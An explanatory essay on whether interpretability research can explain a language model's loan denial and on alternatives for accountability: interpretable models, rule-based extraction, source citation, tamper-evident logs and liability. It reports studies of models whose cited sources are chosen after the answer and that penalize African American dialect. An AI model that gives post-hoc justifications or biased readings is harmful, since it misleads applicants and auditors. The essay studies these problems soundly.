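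Méloux and colleagues measured how much two circuits overlap by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. The average overlap was 0.56 when the team resampled the examples used to find the circuit, and 0.80 when they reworded the prompts. Some changes of settings produced an overlap below 0.1 with a typical circuit. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable, and their average of 0.56 falls below it.

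Better methods can help with part of this. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a method that substantially reduces the variation from resampling, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) works toward guarantees that a circuit will hold under limited changes to the dataset. But Wu and colleagues also find that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits in the model itself. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a model may handle examples of one task by different mechanisms. A circuit that explains one lender's prompt might therefore be wrong for another's, however careful the analysis.

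Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested what this would mean for a regulator. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including a description of the system's general logic. Mahale wrote a program that turned circuits into short statements for such a file, for example that a behavior depends on a few connections in the late layers. The circuits came from GPT-2 small, an old model, on sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to". Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit.

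Two statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the mechanism in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. The disagreement rate was still 27% between circuits of the same size.

The 73% figure probably overstates how often competent analysts would disagree. About a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and a careful analyst would reject these smallest circuits because they gave the right answer only about half the time. But statements from circuits with 2,000 connections still disagreed 57% of the time. The study covers one model and one task, so the rate for a modern model could be higher or lower.

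Feature 4,112 would raise a similar difficulty, because training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers and the features can depend on the seed. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and counted how many features had a close match in the other autoencoder. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two later papers update this result. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares 96 autoencoders with different seeds, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of training data.

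| Study | Language model | What differed | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | About 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 50 million or 500 million tokens | 29% or 47%, depending on the design |

The 75% figure does not show that the method has become more reliable since 2025. Gerasimov and colleagues studied GPT-2, a small model, with far fewer features than the Llama autoencoders had and a looser matching rule. Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders agree less with one another.

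Gerasimov and colleagues offer a practical remedy, which is to train many autoencoders and check whether a feature recurs. Most of their features appeared either in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none. Those that rarely recurred contributed little to the model's predictions and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. An expert who found a matching feature in 95 of 96 autoencoders would have a much stronger case than one who had trained a single autoencoder.

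This check is still necessary when an autoencoder performs well. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders could score similarly on standard tests while sharing few features. In one pair of moderately similar features, the first was labeled as relating to cancer and other medical topics, and the second to mathematical expressions and computer code. The lender's expert and Miller's expert could therefore each present an autoencoder that performs well and still disagree about whether feature 4,112 exists.

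### From an active feature to a reason

Regulation B expects a lender to write something like "length of residence" on a denial notice. To get from "feature 4,112 was active" to a reason of that kind, an expert would have to:

1. Describe what the feature responds to.
2. Check that description on mortgage applications, since labels usually come from general text.
3. Show that removing the feature changes the decision.
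4. Find the fact in Miller's application that activated it.

Only the last step gives Miller something to correct or contest. By then, the expert could confirm the reason by changing that fact and rerunning the model, without mentioning the feature. The feature would still have been useful if it led the expert to a fact nobody had thought to test.

Many features do not lead to any such fact. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responds to percent symbols after proportions or rates. It would probably be active on Miller's application because of the 85% loan-to-value ratio, but a percent symbol is not a reason to refuse credit.

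*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* raises the deeper objection that the concepts in such labels often come from the person explaining the model, and readers can mistake them for the model's own. It also cites studies in which explanations persuaded people without helping them, and sometimes made them rely more on wrong answers. A busy doctor who sees a diagram with a feature named "heart attack" might trust the diagnosis more, even if the diagram doesn't show whether the symptoms justify it.

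Courts accept evidence that lay people cannot follow. Jurors can rely on a DNA match without understanding the chemistry, because other laboratories can repeat the test and an expert can state how often it goes wrong. Nobody can yet give a comparable error rate for the claim that a feature inside a model caused a loan denial. If two experts attribute the same denial to different circuits, a judge has little basis for choosing between them.

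### When outcomes are equal but internals differ

Suppose an internal finding passes all these tests and shows that a lender's model processes Black and White applicants differently, even though it approves both groups at the same rate. The difference in processing could be a wrong already done to the applicants, a sign of future harm, or nothing of concern.

The argument for a present wrong compares the model to a loan officer. An officer who marks down Black applicants' files, then raises the scores because an auditor is watching, has arguably wronged them even if every applicant gets the right decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction", which is broader than the final decision. But much of what is objectionable about the officer is contempt, and a model's activations are not evidence that it feels any, so the wrong would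 have to lie in what the lender knew and did.

Equal approval rates can also hide unequal treatment that does change decisions. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) separates differences caused by a model's direct use of a protected trait from differences inherited from another attribute or from people's backgrounds. These differences can cancel out. Suppose a lender's Black applicants have stronger files and would be approved at a rate of 60%, against 55% for White applicants, but the model's direct use of race lowers their rate by 5 percentage points. Both groups end up at 55%, and some Black applicants have lost loans because of their race. This is a present wrong on almost any view, and a matched-pair audit would reveal it without internal evidence.

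US law gives limited support to claims where no decision changed. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that people whose files the bureau had never sent to a business could not sue for damages in federal court. A racial signal that stayed inside a model and never affected a decision looks similar, although no court appears to have ruled on such a case.

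The second view treats the internal difference as a warning, even if it has not yet affected the model's decisions. Gemma-3 12B had nearly equal approval rates in the mortgage audit but was biased when given Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring prompts. A lender that knows its model separates applicants by race therefore has a reason to test it again whenever the prompt or the model changes. The strength of that reason depends on whether such differences predict later bias, which remains uncertain. In TransUnion, the court also held that a risk of future harm cannot by itself support damages, though it may justify an order to prevent the harm.

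On the third view, an internal difference is harmless if it does not lead to unequal decisions under any realistic prompt. Any model that can read names will process them differently, and removing the information can have side effects, as it did in Gemma-3 12B.

The risk view fits the evidence on Gemma best. Gemma's racial signal has not been shown to affect decisions when nobody steers the model, but the model's bias in the hiring prompts makes later harm hard to dismiss. Such a finding should lead to more audits of the model's decisions, but by itself it would be weak grounds for penalizing the lender.

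### What an auditor is allowed to see

Miller's expert cannot do any of this internal work without access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do in Miller's case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input | Resubmit the application with another name or income |
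| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | See how close the decision was |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis without copying the model's parameters | Use probes, patching, steering and further training |
| White-box | The full model | Do the same, and keep a copy for later checks |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details and internal test results | Find out where a bias came from and who knew about it |

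Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires both white-box and outside-the-box access, partly because a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. For Miller, outside-the-box access might be more useful than the activations, because it could include the emails and test results that show what the lender intended.

In late 2026, an outsider's access depends mostly on the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Gemma and inspect it fully, including any reasoning trace it writes. With a closed model, a customer usually has black-box access and perhaps some token probabilities. By late 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were offering customers summaries instead of raw reasoning traces. A summary is another text written for the user, so it can omit the one sentence in a trace that mentions Miller's county,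 and the customer cannot check whether it has.

Specialist auditors sometimes get more access than the public does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, and that developers who grant deeper access do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely disclosed. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of developers' safety and security. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible.

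Developers and lenders have three main objections to giving auditors more access:

- **Cost.** Tracing a single short prompt can take an expert hours. A lender could reduce the cost by commissioning one deep audit per model instead of one per applicant, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Cheaper tools may also be worse evidence. Ghosh and colleagues could train autoencoders on 1% of the usual data and still reconstruct activations well, but in one design only 2% of the features closely matched those of the full version.
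- **Trade secrets.** Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers. A few members of an audit team could examine the model on the developer's premises under a nondisclosure agreement, then publish a redacted report. The public would have to trust the auditors, so the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties and limits on moving between auditing and industry jobs.
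- **Security.** Someone who copies a model's weights could leak them. De facto white-box access reduces this risk because the auditor sends instructions to the developer's computers and receives only results. Casper and colleagues also suggest secure research rooms.

Some developers have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated, and as a general rule it is, but it holds for the narrow question of whether a different name would have changed Miller's result.

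A lender can avoid most of the dispute over access by using an open-weight model. Miller's expert could then examine the same weights as the lender's expert, but would still need the exact prompt, the documents the model received and the settings it ran with, which only the lender has.

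## Accountability without explaining the model

The lender chose the language model that denied Dana Miller's loan and decided what the model could do. Some researchers would therefore hold the lender accountable for how it designed the decision process, even if nobody can find out why the model denied the loan. Four such designs would handle Miller's application differently.

| Design | What happens to Miller's application | Accountability task it mainly serves | Evidence so far |
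|---|---|---|---|
| An interpretable model decides | A short formula or list of rules approves or denies the loan | Contesting the decision, correcting the system | Tested on real data |
| The language model extracts facts and explicit rules decide | The model fills in a form from the documents, and a visible calculation does the rest | Contesting one fact or one rule | Similar systems tested, but nobody has built the Glassbox proposal |
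| Every claim cites a source | "Savings of $9,000" links to a page of the bank statement | Contesting the facts | Citations tested, but not their value to reviewers |
| A tamper-evident log | The lender records versions, prompts, approvals and outcomes | Assigning fault | Working software, no field study |

### An interpretable model decides

A model that a person can read in full needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions should rely on such models. An explanation that perfectly matched a black box could replace it, but one that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader cannot tell which ones.

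This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. It applies less to a counterfactual confirmed by rerunning the model, which doesn't try to imitate it. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because they don't help a judge or underwriter who knows something outside the data and has to decide how far to adjust the model's answer.

Rudin compares COMPAS, the secret risk score in the Loomis case, with a short list of rules that an algorithm named CORELS learned from Florida records. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

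- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anybody with more than three prior offenses

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest total of errors and length:

$$\text{share of wrong predictions}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error rate by at least one percentage point. The three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A short list also leaves less room for typing mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, the share of 130-entry forms with at least one mistake is

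$$1-0.99^{130}=73\%$$

With three entries it is 3%. The rules are still unfair, since they treat young men more harshly than young women, but a defendant can see that and object to it.

Rudin holds that simple models often do as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables, such as income and debt. But *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that in credit scoring, models that combine many decision trees beat logistic regression by a margin lenders are unwilling to give up. Both claims could be right, because logistic regression is not the only interpretable model. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes newer types, such as explainable boosting machines, as both highly accurate and highly interpretable.

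Rudin proposes two rules for settling such disputes. The stronger one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, so that a regulator could judge whether any gain in accuracy is worth the loss of transparency.

The figures in Miller's application could go straight into an interpretable model. But a short formula cannot process bank statements, letters or doctors' notes, so somebody has to turn them into figures first. If a language model does this, the process becomes opaque again at that step.

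### A language model extracts and explicit rules decide

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of explanations but replies that in many settings nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli's proposal, the Glassbox Framework, takes the decision away from the language model and leaves it the reading:

1. Experts and officials draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the facts that bear on a decision, with probabilities that link them.
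2. A language model reads the documents and proposes a value for each fact.
3. The network checks whether the values fit together. If they don't, the software sends the model back to look at the doubtful one.
4. The network calculates the probability of each outcome, and a language model puts the result into words.
5. The person affected can challenge a particular fact or link.

In Leonelli's invented example, a language model classifies a benefit applicant as unemployed based on their claim, but also detects unclear signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict, and the model rechecks the income evidence and detects no regular income. The network's final probabilities are 0.91 for unemployment, 0.83 for no income, 0.97 for residency, 0.88 for sufficient contributions and 0.87 for eligibility.

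The last figure is too high if the law requires all four conditions, because eligibility cannot be more likely than the least certain of them, which is 0.83. Either the network lets some people qualify without meeting every condition, or the figures are only illustrative. An applicant's lawyer could raise this from the trace alone, which is an advantage over a bare answer from a language model.

Leonelli also wants the network to treat the model's reading as evidence that could be wrong. Suppose 80% of applicants like Miller have enough savings, which is odds of 4 to 1. The language model reads Miller's bank statement as showing too little, and it gives that reading three times as often when savings really are too low. The new odds are

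$$4\times\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{4}{3}$$

or a probability of 57%. Had the network accepted the reading as fact, the probability would have dropped to zero. This protects Miller from a misreading, but it also means that statistics about other people partly override Miller's own bank statement when the reading is right. And somebody has to supply the number three. Leonelli acknowledges that deriving it from a language model's token probabilities is an unsolved problem.

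Nobody has built or tested the Glassbox Framework, but researchers have tested similar, simpler methods. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer ten yes-or-no questions about each borrower in a set of home-equity credit records. A logistic regression then used the answers to predict who was at risk of default, and it was right 69.0% of the time. When the language model predicted risk directly, it was right 50.7% of the time, no better than chance, and it labeled 77% to 85% of borrowers as at risk.

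The test sets had only about 100 borrowers each. The comparison also leaves out a logistic regression on the original credit figures, which needs no language model. A lender would want to see how that regression performs before adopting the method.

Legal researchers have tried similar designs. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a language model translated the facts of tax cases into a formal language and a logic program applied the statute. These systems were more robust than language models alone when the researchers changed the cases or the rules. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) combined a language model with coded rules of Dutch insolvency law and tested it on ten judgments. Giving the model earlier court decisions visibly changed its stated reasoning but hardly changed its scores, so even here the written reasons were a poor guide to what affected the result.

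### Bias in the extraction step

An explicit rule gives a biased result if the facts it receives are biased. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models pairs of short texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. All 19 described the second version less often as professional (by an average of 77 percentage points) and as hireable (by 31 points).

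When only the name changed, every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable, by 3 points on average. A matched-pair audit that swapped only names would have missed the penalty for dialect.

These were judgments of character and style, and the two results above are based on only 15 pairs of introductions. Dialect should matter much less when the model copies an income from a payslip. The danger for Miller comes from fields such as "gave a credible reason for the missed payment", where the language model makes a judgment that the scorecard then uses as a fact. Lenders could reduce the risk by having the model extract only items that a person can check against a document.

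Extraction can also lose information. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) rewrote 1,000 medical exam cases in the voices of a clinician and of patients, and gave them to open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models chose a different form, marked by visual hallucinations. When the text read "no hallucinations", eight of 11 chose correctly.

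On average, accuracy was 9.8 points lower for the patients' versions. Singh and colleagues then had each model fill in a fixed form and answer from the form alone. This halved the gap to 4.9 points but also lowered overall accuracy by 4.9 points. Rewriting the patient's account as a clinical summary narrowed the gap by about as much and raised accuracy by 2.2 points, although the models sometimes invented plausible details.

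The form had no field for home remedies or for things the patient had been exposed to. Facts without a field are left out of the decision, and the record of the calculation doesn't show the omission. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) adds that the style of hospital notes varies between patient groups, with simpler wording for patients who don't speak English, so extraction might work less well for some groups.

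The process can also become opaque after the calculation, when a language model handles the result. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which a logic solver rules on the facts, but a language model then combines its result with similar cases and legal principles to produce the judgment. The Glassbox proposal also uses a language model to write up the result. Miller should therefore receive the calculation along with the letter.

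### Every claim points to a source

In the earlier example of a mixed lending system, a language model misread Miller's bank statement, and the denial letter correctly cited "insufficient savings" as the reason. A link from the savings figure to the page it came from would let Miller spot the error in a minute.

In *Auditable by Construction*, Lunyakin (2026) built a system of this kind for financial analysis. It stores evidence in a graph that links each company to its filings, their pages and the passages on those pages, and it records the path it took to reach each passage. Lunyakin compared it with ordinary keyword search on 145 questions about company reports, using one language model with 8 billion parameters.

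| Measure | Keyword search | Lunyakin's system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| Match between cited and correct sources (F1) | 0.463 | 0.515 |
| Evidence from the wrong company | 16.8% | 0% |
| Evidence from the wrong period | 23.0% | 20.5% |

F1 combines precision, the share of cited sources that are correct, with recall, the share of correct sources that the answer cites. If an answer cites three passages, two of them correct, and there are four correct passages in all, then

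$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{4}}{\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2}{4}}=0.57$$

The new system cited better sources but was no more accurate. It got 16 questions right, and keyword search got 17. The scoring was strict, but in a more lenient check of 30 answers from each system, only 30% of the new system's answers and 23% of keyword search's were accepted. Most answers were still wrong, and a reviewer would still have had to check every citation.

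None of the evidence came from the wrong company. That is useful, but it is because the software forbids evidence from any company other than the one in the question, and Lunyakin concedes that a keyword search could apply the same filter. The software did not filter by year, and about a fifth of the evidence came from the wrong year. Lunyakin has not yet tested whether the recorded paths help a reviewer work faster or catch more errors, which are the benefits a bank would be paying for.

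A correct citation can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) named this problem post-rationalization, in which the model answers first and then looks for a source that fits. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for it by copying four words of a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asking again. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary.

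The citation moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Further training that rewarded models for correct answers did not help. The test is a little harsh, because the altered passage now contains part of the claim. It also doesn't prove that the original citation was false. But it shows that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites.

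The citation is still useful to Miller, who can check whether the bank statement shows $9,000. But a letter could link every figure to the right page without showing which ones counted against the loan.

### A tamper-evident record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators would need records of versions, prompts, approvals and waived safety checks to assign fault, but many organizations scatter these records across emails, configuration files and separate tracking tools.

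Ojewale and colleagues propose a single log in which every entry depends on the one before it:

$$c_i=H(e_i,\,c_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one letter changes. If a manager backdates the approval of a new prompt in entry 40, that entry's code no longer matches, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. A manager who controlled the whole file could recalculate that code and every later one, so the lender should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping for this purpose.

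They have published working software, but nobody has studied whether such logs change how a bank or hospital behaves. For privacy, the software stores codes in place of the full requests and responses, with at most a short preview of the text. A code can confirm that a document is the one the model received, but nobody can recover the document from it. A lender that wants to rerun Miller's application later has to keep the full text somewhere else.

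The log's main limit, which Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, is that it shows the order of events but not what caused them. In their hospital scenario, an assistant drafts visit notes, and some patients get late follow-up after abnormal test results. If the delays began the week after somebody changed the prompt, the log gives investigators a good lead, but they would still have to rerun old cases with both prompts to find out whether the change caused the delays.

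### Liability and outcome monitoring

Two other approaches hold deployers accountable without requiring any explanation. Strict liability makes a lender or hospital pay for the harm its system causes, even if nobody was careless. Outcome monitoring tracks how often the system is wrong and requires a response when the error rate rises, such as a return to an earlier version. Both approaches give the deployer a reason to prevent errors, which it can usually do better than a patient can.

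Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that evidence of good results should not replace interpretability, partly because several court precedents on medical negligence work badly once a model's recommendation has the same standing as a human instruction. Strict liability would avoid that problem because the patient would not have to prove negligence. But the patient would still have to show that the recommendation caused the harm, which can be hard if the illness might have taken the same course anyway.

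Both approaches suit medicine better than lending, because doctors eventually discover a missed cancer, while lenders usually don't find out that they wrongly refused a loan. If a lender approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, it can count the defaults among those 7,000, but it can't count how many of the other 3,000 would have repaid. It could estimate that number by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects. Without such a sample, a model that refuses too many good borrowers may look excellent.

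A model's average accuracy is also little help in judging its decision about one person. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud detection model that handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. When auditors asked why it had blocked a particular transaction, the team could not give an adequate answer, even though all the performance dashboards looked healthy. At that accuracy the model would make about 770 mistakes a day, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which transactions they were. This is one researcher's account of one system, but the same limit applies to any model judged only by its error rate.

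*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes the broader objection that accountability, unlike merely receiving information, requires being able to question the rationale for a decision. Compensation and low error rates don't give Miller that ability. Miller would not know whether to correct a mistyped income, pay down a debt, apply elsewhere or sue, and could not claim compensation for an error without some reason to suspect one.
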